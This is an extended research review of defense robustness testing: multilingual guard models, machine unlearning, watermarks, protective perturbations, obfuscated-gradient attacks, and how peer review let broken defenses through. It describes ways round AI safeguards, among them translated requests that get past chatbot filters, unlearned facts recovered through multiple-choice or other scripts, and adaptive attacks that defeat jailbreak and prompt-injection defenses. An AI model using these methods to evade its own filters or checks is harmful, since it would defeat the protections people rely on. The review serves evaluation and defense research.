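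The test has several weaknesses. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The sentences in different languages were not translations of each other, so some may have been harder to judge. Sabadin and colleagues also work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behavior. Still, another guard's developers found a similar weakness on its intended task. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a version built to check chatbot answers in 17 languages missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English.

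Translation also seems harder than rewording for filters to handle. *ICCU* (2026) tested a classifier that blocks questions about topics a model is supposed to have forgotten. The classifier handled paraphrased questions well but did much worse on translated ones. A rival method that compares questions using a multilingual text encoder remained stable in the languages reported.

### Forgotten facts that return in another format

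Machine unlearning tries to remove particular facts, such as private details or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model so that users can't extract them even if they get past its refusals. Researchers usually check whether this worked by asking the model about those facts, and the answer can depend on how they ask.

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, trained models on 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors, then applied unlearning to some of that material. The models appeared to have forgotten it when asked in the original format, but the amount forgotten varied widely when the researchers used multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank, analogy and other formats.

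Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured the same effect with facts about 200 famous people. Training the model to say it doesn't know cut the probability of the right answer by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% for multiple choice. A second method, which makes the original text less probable, cut that probability by 49% for fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice answer is a letter such as "A", and unlearning had suppressed names and dates but not letters.

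Changing the language or script can have the same effect. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning with Hindi questions written in Latin letters. In one example, the probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was written in Hindi script.

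Skow and colleagues tested unlearning across 174 combinations of language and script. They scored removal on a scale where 100% matches a model that never learned the facts. One common method, RMU, averaged 100% in the language used for unlearning but 64% when both question and answer were in another language. A second, SimNPO, dropped from 97% to 82%. Unlearning in every language at once would close more of these gaps, but they found that it also did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep.

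Some apparent recoveries of unlearned information are less serious than they look. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so a user could get a private address this way only if they already had a short list containing it. One of Joshi's formats supplies all the facts in the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model retained them. Feng, Xu and colleagues similarly object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests put substantial new information into the model.

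That objection doesn't apply to questions that are only reworded. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that models often answered paraphrased questions about facts they seemed to have forgotten, and it counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase. This rule is strict but reasonable for private data, since a person needs only one wording that works. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that unlearning carried over poorly to reworded questions about the same claims.

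### What tests of deployed systems can show

A test of a commercial chatbot measures the failure rate of one version at one time. Companies update their models, often without saying what changed, so Wei and colleagues collected all the data for each model within six days. One of their attacks on GPT-4 hid the request in a text encoding. When Yong and colleagues tried it on the June 2023 version, it worked on 0.2% of requests, perhaps because OpenAI had added a safeguard against it. An outsider sees only the final answer and can't tell whether such a change came from better refusal training or from a filter that detects one trick. A low failure rate under translation is therefore weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks, which have defeated most of the published jailbreak defenses tested.

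Grading the answers introduces further errors. Few research teams have speakers of every language they test, so most translate the answers into English or have an AI model grade them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that poor writing in weakly supported languages can be mistaken for a safety result. Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 1,000 requests, and the grader wrongly marks 2% of the other 995 as harmful. The measured rate is then about 2.5% instead of 0.5%. If the grader makes this mistake more often in Zulu than in English, the results will show a gap between the languages even when none exists. In Neuwinger's study, two judges from another model family agreed on the direction of the main results in a sample of 5,000 answers, so one grader's mistakes are unlikely to have produced them.

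Small samples exaggerate the gap between languages too. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, the best and worst languages would differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone with 100 test cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. A ranking based on a few dozen requests per language would mostly reflect chance. The guard models' gaps between languages in hateful sentences missed were well above what chance would produce, but for Qwen3Guard (8B) and PolyGuard, the gaps in harmless sentences flagged were no larger than chance would explain.

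Olmo's scores also show that results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. However, safety training in some languages can improve safety in others. When Neuwinger's team trained a smaller Olmo model on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, its rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3% across the 60 languages tested. Languages missing from the training improved almost as much as those included, a better result than Shen's team had with Llama 2. But the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, and a second round of training only reduced it to 19.8%. A developer who has fixed one language therefore has to test the others, using both harmful and harmless requests.

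## How many defenses failed, out of how many tested

No research team appears to have tested a random sample of published defenses against the same edits, so nobody knows what share would fail. The available counts come from studies that chose their targets for reasons other than getting a representative sample.

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 watermarks for speech and music and re-tested nine that had public code against 22 kinds of distortion, including compression, playing the audio aloud and re-recording it, and imitating the voice with an AI model. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven perturbations meant to stop face editing and face swapping, and measured how much of each one's effect remained after JPEG compression, blur and two kinds of noise.

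| Study | Tested | How chosen | Effort level | Failed | Meaning of "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 12 perturbations against model training | Representative of three designs | One-step edit | 12 | The better of two edits brought accuracy to at least 74% |
| Hönig and colleagues | 3 style protections | Prominent tools | Off-the-shelf AI model | 3 | Copies of protected art won about 40% of votes or more |
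| Pleimling and colleagues | 6 image protections and watermarks | Strong results, public code, variety | Off-the-shelf AI model | 6 | Any loss of protection |
| Sun and colleagues | 8 portrait protections | Public code, widely cited or recent | Incidental | 8 | Any loss of protection |
| Baek and colleagues | 7 face protections | Variety of designs | One-step edit | 0 or 7, depending on the face generator | Lost more than half its effect |
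| Lee and Cho | 8 image watermarks | Marks in the starting noise, two of them their own | Off-the-shelf AI model, then a one-step edit | 1 | Detection below 50% |
| Wen and colleagues | 9 audio watermarks | Public code | Mixed | 9 | Did not withstand every distortion |
| Shill and Nandi | 162 pairs of text detector and edit | Widely used detectors | One-step edit or off-the-shelf AI model | 93 | Significantly lower two-sided AUROC |
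| Jiang and colleagues | 14 image detectors | Existing detectors and their own | Incidental | 4 | Lost two or more points of accuracy at JPEG quality 75 |
| Marx and Dunaiski | 7 chatbot models | Commercial models from 2024 and 2025 | Off-the-shelf AI model (translation) | 1 | Harmful answers to over 10% of requests in some language |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections | Published, mostly with attack success rates near zero | Tailored attack | Most | Attack success rate above 90% |

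Adding up the "Failed" column would give a meaningless total because one row counts pairs instead of defenses, Mist appears in three of the studies, and each study defines failure differently.

### How the count moves with the definition

Pleimling's team tested only six schemes, but the number that failed depends heavily on what counts as failure.

| What counts as failure | Schemes that failed |
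|---|---|
| Any loss after an off-the-shelf image model | 6 of 6 |
| Most pictures lose their protection after an image model | 3 or 4 of 6 |
| The same, after an image model or the 0.7% crop | 4 or 5 of 6 |
| The same, also allowing a tailored attack with a 10% crop | 5 or 6 of 6 |
| Most pictures lose their protection after plain smoothing | 1 of 3 tested |

Mist is the uncertain case in the middle rows, because it fails by the classifier's top three guesses but not by its first guess.

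The number of defenses that count as failed depends as much on the choice of edit as on the threshold. VINE mostly survived the image model but not the tiny crop, and PRC survived smoothing but not regeneration. VINE would have passed a study that used only image models, and both would have passed a study that used only smoothing.

Compression and resizing weakened all eight portrait protections in Sun's study. If a protection's effect is measured as the gap between its similarity score and 1, the edits removed 76% of the effect for DF-RAP and at most 43% for the other seven. All eight therefore failed if any weakening counts as failure, but only DF-RAP failed if failure means losing more than half the effect. The count of one may be too low, because Sun's team did not run the edits on unprotected portraits.

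DF-RAP did much better in Baek's study than in Sun's. Both teams tested it against StarGAN, a face-editing model, and Baek's team found that it kept about 80% of its effect on average. The edits in Baek's study did not include resizing, which caused most of the loss in Sun's test.

Baek's measure can also favor weak defenses, because a strong defense can lose a larger share of its effect and still disrupt the output more than a weak one. Against DiffAE, another face editor, Anti-Forgery disrupted the output least of the seven protections and kept the largest share of its effect, 97%. PGD, a standard method for computing perturbations, disrupted the output most and kept the smallest share, 57%.

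The choice of photographs can reverse the count of failed defenses. Against the face-swapping model DiffSwap, all seven protections kept less than half their effect on one standard set of portraits and at least 85% on another. Because all seven results differed in the same direction, the difference is more likely due to the percentage measure than to the protections. Most of the protections had barely disturbed DiffSwap to begin with, so small changes in the output produce large changes in the percentage.

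Shill and Nandi's total of 93 pairs combines very different results from two collections of texts. When both human and AI texts were edited, detection got significantly worse for 39 of the 99 pairs of detector and edit on RAID and 54 of the 63 on DetectRL. Both collections were tested with the same nine detectors but had only one edit in common, so much of the difference probably comes from the edits.

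A significant drop can also be too small to matter in practice. With DIPPER paraphrasing on RAID, four of the nine detectors failed when measured by one-sided AUROC, and all nine failed when measured by detections at a strict threshold. Three failed if failing means losing more than half of those detections.

### What a perfect record of failure would prove

Suppose a team draws n defenses at random from a large number of published ones, and all n fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

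p = 0.05^(1/n)

If six randomly chosen defenses all fail, we can be 95% confident that at least about 61% of all defenses are breakable, because with a lower share, all six would fail less than 5% of the time. With 12 failures out of 12, the bound rises to about 78%. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% of defenses are breakable would take 59 failures in a row.

The lower bound on the failure rate drops quickly if some defenses don't fail. With three failures out of six, it is about 15%. For eight defenses, it is 69% if all fail and 0.6% if only one does. Sun's results can be counted as either eight failures or one, depending on the definition of failure, so even a random sample would tell us little about the failure rate until researchers agreed on a definition.

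The formula does not apply to the studies in the table, because none of them chose its defenses at random. It also assumes that the results are independent, but several of the 12 methods in Liu's study are closely related. For example, Robust Error-Minimizing is Error-Minimizing with a stand-in model trained to resist perturbations. An edit that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other, so the 12 failures provide less evidence than failures of 12 unrelated methods would.

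### Which defenses get re-tested

Pleimling's count of over 30 image-protection papers since 2024 comes from a published list of 54 image papers, some of them older. The team re-tested six of the 54, and only three of those six date from 2024 or later. Re-tests by the other teams described so far bring the total re-tested to roughly 15.

Because selection was not random, the six failures prove only that at least 11% of the 54 schemes can fail. They do not establish whether any of the other 48 can.

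Selection can bias the count in either direction. Pleimling's team chose schemes that clearly outperformed earlier ones, so the average scheme on the list may be weaker. Like most teams, they also favored schemes with public code, which may differ from the rest. Baek and colleagues list 14 published defenses against deepfakes, seven of which have public code. Developers had tested robustness to edits for five of those seven, but for only two of the seven without public code. This suggests that re-testing only defenses with public code may favor the more carefully tested work, though the numbers are small.

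Developers had tested transformations in seven of the 14 cases on that list, which also gives a rough idea of how common such testing is. For watermarks, these tests are common but often narrow. Wen's team found that developers of audio watermarks had mainly tested direct changes to the signal, such as noise and compression, and that none had demonstrated robustness to re-recording. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) examines watermarks that cover only part of a picture. Earlier evidence on their robustness came mainly from the papers that introduced two such schemes, and one of those papers did not apply any distortions to its partly marked pictures.

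Other choices make failures more likely to appear in the record. For example, Pleimling's team picked an edit after finding a weakness in VINE. The bias toward publishing successful attacks also skews comparisons, even when a study reports every defense it tested. Suppose half of all defenses fail, many teams each test six at random, and only studies with at least five failures get published. About 11% of the studies would be published, with an average failure rate of 86%.

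Defenses that survive tend to appear in papers with another purpose, such as presenting a new scheme. For example, Lee and Cho's comparison included two watermarks of their own.

### What the counts support for each family

Protective perturbations have the worst record. When researchers looked for an edit or image model that worked against them, they removed most of the protection from all 12 methods meant to prevent training, at least on small images, and much of it from all three tools meant to prevent style copying. Ordinary image sharing does less damage, although two of the protections in Sun's study had little effect to begin with.

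Image watermarks have a mixed record. In Lee and Cho's study, three watermarks designed by other researchers, Gaussian Shading, TAG-WM and T2SMark, survived almost every edit. Abud and colleagues tested watermarks against 34 attacks and also found that they withstood ordinary distortions clearly better than stronger attacks that change a picture's content. But neither Lee and Cho nor Pleimling's team tested Gaussian Shading, TAG-WM or T2SMark against the removal method that worked on PRC, so surviving the other edits is not evidence that they would resist it.

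All nine audio watermarks failed, but to pass they had to withstand 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, so the result may make them look weaker than they are. The image watermarks VINE and PRC would fail a similar rule, even though each survives many edits.

There are too few independent tests of different text watermarking schemes to give a failure rate. In one study, translation weakened all three schemes tested. Most of the evidence on paraphrasing covers only the green-list method.

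The share of detectors that fail depends on the edit, so any failure rate has to be given for a specific edit. No single edit weakened all nine text detectors in Shill and Nandi's study, and an edit that defeated one sometimes helped another. Ordinary JPEG compression hardly affected most of Jiang's image detectors.

Translating a single request now gets past the safeguards of few commercial chatbots, but tailored attacks have defeated most of the published chatbot defenses tested. These results are not directly comparable because the translation test covered complete products and the tailored attacks targeted individual defenses.

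### What a random audit would need

An audit would start from a complete list of papers that claim a particular kind of defense, such as the 54 on Pleimling's list. A random sample of about 17 would estimate the failure rate on that list to within 20 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a sample of about 35 would narrow this to 10 points. Each kind of defense would need its own sample, because an average over watermarks and chatbot filters would not show the failure rate of either.

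The auditors could not replace a paper that lacks code with one that has it, because that would bring back the selection bias. They would have to rebuild the method from its description, as Baek's team did for one protection, or report it as untested. Untested defenses quickly widen the range of possible failure rates. If the auditors drew 20 defenses, could test only ten and found that five failed, the failure rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

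They would also have to choose the edits, set their strengths and define failure before the draw. They should count results separately for each level of effort, so that a screenshot and a tailored attack aren't in the same count. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) proposes also labeling each edit as never used in training, used at similar strengths, or used only at other strengths. Without the last label, developers can train a watermark on one width of blur, test it on another and describe the result as robustness to unseen edits.

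An audit would first have to check that each defense works on unedited material. In a small user study by Pleimling's team, people saw no significant difference in quality between pictures generated from Mist-protected photographs and from clean ones, even before any attack, so an audit that used this measure would have no protective effect to test. The auditors would also need to apply every edit to unprotected material, to separate the loss of protection from the damage the edit itself does.

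The number of image collections the audit needs depends on the defense. Abud's team found that watermarks ranked in largely the same order on five collections, so one or two might be enough to test them. The reversal in Baek's DiffSwap results suggests that face protections need more.

A common measure would be harder to find. Pleimling and colleagues considered a single benchmark infeasible even for their own case studies, because each scheme had different data and a different goal. An audit could still apply one rule to every defense, such as counting it as failed if it no longer works for more than half of the items it originally protected. The auditors would have to let developers check the settings and then publish every result, including those for defenses that did not fail.

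## What peer review has let through

Without such an audit, the best evidence on what reviewers miss comes from re-tests of accepted conference papers. The longest record of re-tests is for image classifiers, which can misidentify an object when faint, carefully computed noise is added to the image. Researchers first proposed JPEG compression and similar edits as defenses for these classifiers.

### Edits as defenses

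In 2016, Dziugaite and colleagues called JPEG compression far from a solution, because it undid only the faintest noise they tried and even the stronger noise was barely visible. Guo, Rana and colleagues were more optimistic in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017). They tested cropping, JPEG compression, reducing each color to eight levels, and two more elaborate methods that rebuild a picture from a random selection of its pixels or from small patches of clean photographs. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2018.

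Guo and colleagues' best defense stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the classifier but did not know about the defense, and 90% of attacks by someone without the classifier. The researchers wanted edits that would still work against an attacker who knew about them, but neither figure measures that. They expected the two elaborate edits to work against such an attacker because the edits are random and because attack software can't easily trace how a small change in a pixel affects their output.

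### Obfuscated gradients

To fool a classifier, attack software usually calculates a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each color value in an image would raise the classifier's error. It shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, then repeats. Some defenses make this calculation useless without making the classifier much harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this flaw and showed how to get around defenses that have it.

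Suppose a defense rounds each color value to the nearest multiple of 36, which leaves eight levels. Values of 100 and 101 both become 108, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way the attack software should change the value. But lowering the value to 89 produces 72, so a somewhat larger change still reaches the classifier. The attack fails because the software can't find a harmful change, although one may exist.

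Athalye and colleagues round the picture as usual when they compute the classifier's answer, but calculate the gradient as if rounding changed nothing, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is roughly right because the rounded picture resembles the original. Random edits also hide the gradient, because each calculation reflects only one random choice. For these edits, the researchers average over many choices with Expectation over Transformation, which designers also use to harden perturbations. A third group of defenses processes the picture so many times that the gradient becomes extremely large or vanishes.

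The team examined all nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and did not rely on a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and the seventh partially, reducing accuracy to 55%. Against the strongest defense from Guo's team, accuracy fell to zero at the lowest noise level Guo's team had considered. One of the six was a method for detecting noisy pictures, and its developers had not intended it as a defense.

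The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on pictures with noise designed to fool it. The nine defenses were a complete set of one kind of paper at one conference, so seven failures out of nine is a real failure rate for that group, unlike most of the counts in the previous section.

JPEG compression failed as a defense for classifiers but works as an attack on protective perturbations such as PhotoGuard's, because in both cases the side that acts last has the advantage. Someone attacking a classifier can learn that its owner compresses images and then compute noise that survives compression, whereas an artist has to add protective noise before an attacker processes the image. PhotoGuard's developers left JPEG off their list of likely attacks, although Dziugaite's team had shown seven years earlier that it removes faint noise.

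### The same errors in later papers

Researchers responded to these failures by testing more of their own defenses with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its developers had claimed. Most gave no protection at all. All but one of the teams behind the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

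Many of the original adaptive tests were not adapted to the defense being tested. Developers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adjusting it. One of the 13 defenses disrupted gradients on purpose, two years after Athalye's team had explained why that doesn't work. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they picked, but they picked for variety, so the fact that all 13 failed doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general.

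Security conferences have also accepted defenses that were later broken. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted a defense called AI-Guardian in 2023. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, found that a classifier with this defense was no more robust than an undefended one. A year later, the same conference accepted SABRE, which filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced its accuracy under attack to zero by correcting one line of the evaluation code. The SABRE team had used BPDA, a method for getting around obfuscated gradients, even though the real gradient was available and more useful for the attack.

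Reviewers could have noticed problems with SABRE without running any code. For one set of speech recordings, the paper reported that accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under one. It also reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every value by up to half the full range. That attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

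The SABRE team replied that their filter acts more strongly on noisier inputs, and that the clean recordings probably contained some noise. That could explain the first result. They accepted the theory on the second but said an attack might not find the necessary change. This concedes the criticism, because a test that misses an attack known to exist is too weak to support the claim. They also released three revised versions of the code, and Carlini undermined each with a one-line change.

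In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found obfuscated gradients again, this time in a defense released as a preprint. The defense makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds noise and random color changes, and combines the classifier's predictions. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on one collection of pictures and 48% on another. Adaptive attacks reduced these to 11% and 14%. Because the defense was a preprint, this result is evidence about how developers test defenses, not about peer review.

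This case also shows that re-tests need checking. The first version of the report, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), reported remaining accuracy of 4% and 1%. Its attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the noise could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the mistake. The corrected figures still refute the original claim, but the first version made the defense look almost worthless.

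### Chatbot defenses

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Most of the 12 chatbot defenses that Nasr's team defeated had looked almost unbreakable in the developers' own tests, which typically used a fixed set of old attack prompts or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defense. The team considers this testing worse than that done for image classifiers a decade earlier.

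These results measure strong attacks, not simple transformations. The researchers assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, and for several filters their software received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected group of scenarios, the participants together defeated every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defense that fails against these attacks may still stop someone who only translates or rewords a request.

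The 12 defenses aren't a clean sample of peer-reviewed work either, because they include Model Armor, a Google product, and the version of Meta's Prompt Guard in the LlamaFirewall toolkit. Both let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. The study is better evidence that static tests mislead the reviewers and companies that rely on them.

### Why reviewers miss failures

Few reviewers seem to have publicly explained why they approved a defense that later failed, so most explanations come from the people who broke it. Carlini helped write all the re-tests described in this section, so the record depends heavily on one researcher's choices and opinions.

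The best-supported explanation is that developers choose which attacks to test their own defense against. One of the ICLR 2018 defenses resized and padded pictures at random, and its developers dismissed an attack that accounted for many of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Another team tested its randomized defense only with single-step attacks. The SABRE team said that designing attacks against its own defense was outside the paper's scope, although the paper had described SABRE as robust to adaptive attacks.

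Weak comparisons also make a defense look better. SABRE's developers compared it with ME-Net, a similar defense that Tramèr's team had defeated. They told Carlini they knew this, but they had not mentioned it in the paper. They also reported that attacks beat ordinary adversarial training more than 70% of the time on a set of handwritten digits, when the established figure was 11%. They attributed the difference to using a shorter version of the training. A specialist might have noticed that the figure was wrong, but other readers would have seen a large improvement. The Glaze and Mist evaluations had a similar problem because they used weak forms of purification.

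Missing code doesn't fully explain why peer review accepted defenses that could be broken. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 papers had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote, yet three of those four defenses were broken. Code for the 13 defenses in the 2020 study was either public or available on request, and all 13 were broken. Public code makes re-testing much easier but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

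Even reviewers who ran the code would often have confirmed the mistaken result, because they would have been repeating a test that was too weak. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the accuracy that Guo's team had reported before reducing it to zero. Zhang and colleagues also got results consistent with the developers' own before trying a better attack.

Reviewers have limited time. An automated list at Waseda University uses a classifier to find papers on attacks against machine learning and defenses against them. It contains 2,806 papers from the year to September 2026, or about eight a day. This indicates how much there is to review, though the classifier makes some mistakes and the list doesn't record how long anyone spends on a paper. Reviewers' expertise also varies. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS, a major computer-security conference, warns authors that any committee member may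 have to review any paper.

Lack of time doesn't explain the SABRE decision well, because two of the paper's results looked impossible. Carlini gave GPT-4 an existing checklist for testing defenses and an image of part of the paper, pointed it to a passage or figure, and asked for one concern. GPT-4 identified both results. Carlini chose where it should look, so this didn't test automated review, but it shows that applying the checklist would have taken minutes. ACM CCS reviewers couldn't do the same with a public chatbot, because the conference forbids uploading any part of a confidential submission.

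The last explanation is that a new defense earns researchers more credit than a re-test. Carlini suggests that reviewers find near-perfect robustness more tempting than a small improvement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting the mistakes they publish, and propose a separate track for refutations and critiques. Neither source measures how reviewers treat new defenses and re-tests. Conferences have published large re-tests, including the study of nine defenses at ICML and the study of 13 at NeurIPS. But both studies also presented new methods, and a researcher who breaks a single defense with a known method has less to offer a conference.

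### What conferences have changed

Recent rules have mostly improved access to code. The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading security conference, introduced an open-science policy in 2025. For 2026, it required authors to share code and data when they submitted a paper, or explain why they couldn't, and told them reviewers would use the material. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, a paper loses its acceptance if the promised material turns out to be unavailable. ACM CCS adopted a similar policy for 2026 and may reject a paper if reviewers can't evaluate a central claim without the missing code. In 2026, IEEE S&P, which accepted AI-Guardian and SABRE, only "strongly encouraged" authors to share their code if their paper was accepted.

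None of these policies requires reviewers to attack a defense. At ACM CCS, a separate committee can check that the code runs and reproduces the main results, but this is optional and happens after acceptance. USENIX and ACM CCS also tell reviewers that they need not read supplementary appendices, where authors often put additional tests.

Both conferences now ask that papers on machine learning security include a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they can do. This should make it harder to leave adaptive attacks out of scope without saying so. But USENIX's 2027 guidance does not ask for an adaptive attack. It also excludes work that mainly concerns robustness to noise and has no deliberate adversary. Read strictly, this rule would exclude a study of whether watermarks survive screenshots and uploads, since nobody in that study is trying to remove them.

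Conferences have changed their rules on re-tests in different directions. For 2026, USENIX invited papers that verify or refute earlier results, but its 2027 call lists "No Replication submissions" among its changes. Researchers can presumably still submit a new attack on an old defense as original work, but a plain re-test no longer has a category. By contrast, the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines list negative results as a type of contribution. NeurIPS also announced on its blog that its track for evaluations and datasets welcomes negative results and critical analyses. It is too early to tell whether more re-tests will appear after these changes.

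### What reviewers can be expected to catch

A reviewer can judge whether a claim is plausible and whether the tests fit it, but can't certify that a defense is secure. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. The 2018 study listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that works better than a repeated one, and cautioned that they might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat a defense without these signs as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that passing this checklist proves little. The warning signs can still justify rejecting a paper's evidence when they appear.

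The published record also leaves out the flawed papers that reviewers rejected. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers on defenses, of which 80 are flawed. If reviewers reject three quarters of the flawed papers and a quarter of the sound ones, they accept 20 flawed papers and 15 sound ones. More than half of the published defenses would then fail, even though reviewers caught most of the flawed ones. A high failure rate among published defenses therefore means that acceptance is weak evidence for a defense, but it doesn't prove that review is useless.

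Some failures after publication are normal in security research, which depends on outsiders attacking proposed defenses. The 2018 re-test helped make adaptive testing standard for image classifiers within two years, and it gave readers better reason to trust adversarial training. But public failures only help if later developers take them into account. SABRE's developers did not try the kind of attack that had defeated ME-Net, and many developers of chatbot defenses went back to static tests. Failures found after publication also do more harm to users of image protections, who can't update pictures already in circulation.

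Stricter review could keep useful partial defenses from being published. Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth having because filters block some unsophisticated attacks, even though determined attackers got past every one the researchers tested. Tramèr and colleagues say some of the techniques behind the 13 defenses may still improve robustness. Reviewers would probably have rejected most of this work if they had demanded resistance to every known attack, just as a user who demands perfect protection would reject Glaze.

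Researchers can test a defense more strictly and still get their paper accepted if they claim less. One of the two ICLR 2018 defenses that held up kept only 16% accuracy when its developers ran a strong attack on it, while ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70% at the same noise level. They reported the 16% figure, ICLR accepted the paper, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15% in their own evaluation.

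## How to stress-test a defense claim before publication

Before publishing, developers could have used tools they already had to find many of the failures described so far. An eleven-step test procedure would have caught them.

| Step | A failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| State exactly what the defense prevents | The SABRE paper called the defense robust to adaptive attacks, but its developers considered designing such attacks out of scope |
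| Check that the defense works before any edit | TensorClog hardly protected pictures even when nobody edited them |
| Try each edit from mild to severe | Glaze's developers tested JPEG compression only at very low quality |
| Combine edits in sequence | Detection of Tree-Ring was 63–80% after an AI edit and 36–47% after one more distortion |
| Use current AI models | Mist's developers tested purification with an old, low-resolution model |
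| Keep the best of several attempts | Attackers recovered 63% to 78% of UnGANable's protected faces, depending on how they worded the instruction |
| Edit both classes | A detector that flagged 98% of edited human texts looked nearly perfect when researchers edited only the AI texts |
| Give all files the same history | Compression seemed to improve an image detector because only the real pictures were already JPEGs |
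| Fix the threshold in advance | Tests on DetectRL reset the threshold for each edit, which hid any rise in false positives |
| Check that the edited item is still useful | Commercial humanizers evaded detectors but often changed names and numbers |
| Have outsiders attack the defense | Adaptive attacks got past most of 12 chatbot defenses more than 90% of the time |

Several of these steps come from guidance for image classifiers, especially the checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses known at the time did not. Developers can also train a defense to survive exactly the edits on a fixed list, so testers should keep a few edits and strengths secret until the defense is final.

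### Stating the claim

A precise claim states what outcome the defense prevents, whom it stops and how much effort that person makes. "Protects artists from AI imitation" specifies none of these, so the defense's developer can dismiss almost any counterexample as a misunderstanding. A single user study could refute a more precise claim, such as "If someone resaves a protected picture as a JPEG and trains Stable Diffusion 2.1 on it, most viewers will prefer an imitation made from unprotected art."

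Carlini and colleagues say attackers, too, should address the claim the developer made. If a developer claims only that a watermark survives compression, showing that an image model can remove it is useful but doesn't refute the claim.

They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. A developer may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A watermark key only partly meets this standard, because a company can issue a new key for future output, but marks already in circulation still depend on the old one.

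Some researchers consider stopping an attacker who doesn't know about the defense only a bare minimum. That standard is too strict for a watermark whose developer claims only that it survives uploads and screenshots, since nobody is attacking it in those cases. The developer can test ordinary handling alone, as long as they don't claim more.

### Choosing the edits

Testing starts with a check that the misuse succeeds on unprotected material, because a method that works poorly there would make any defense look strong. Before testing any protection, Hönig and colleagues ran a user study to confirm that their copying method worked on unprotected art.

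Each edit then needs to be tested at a range of strengths. For JPEG, that might mean quality settings of 95, 85, 75, 65, 50 and 30, with a result for each. Severe compression can ruin the picture for the attacker too, so if an attack works at quality 75 and fails at 30, the failure doesn't show that the protection recovered.

Ten edits at three strengths require 30 tests when applied singly, but 810 when applied in ordered pairs of different edits. Developers can start with sequences that occur in practice, and should apply the edits in the same order. Sun and colleagues describe pictures that a device resizes for its screen and a platform then compresses, but they tested compression followed by resizing. The results could differ, because compression after resizing discards detail from the smaller picture.

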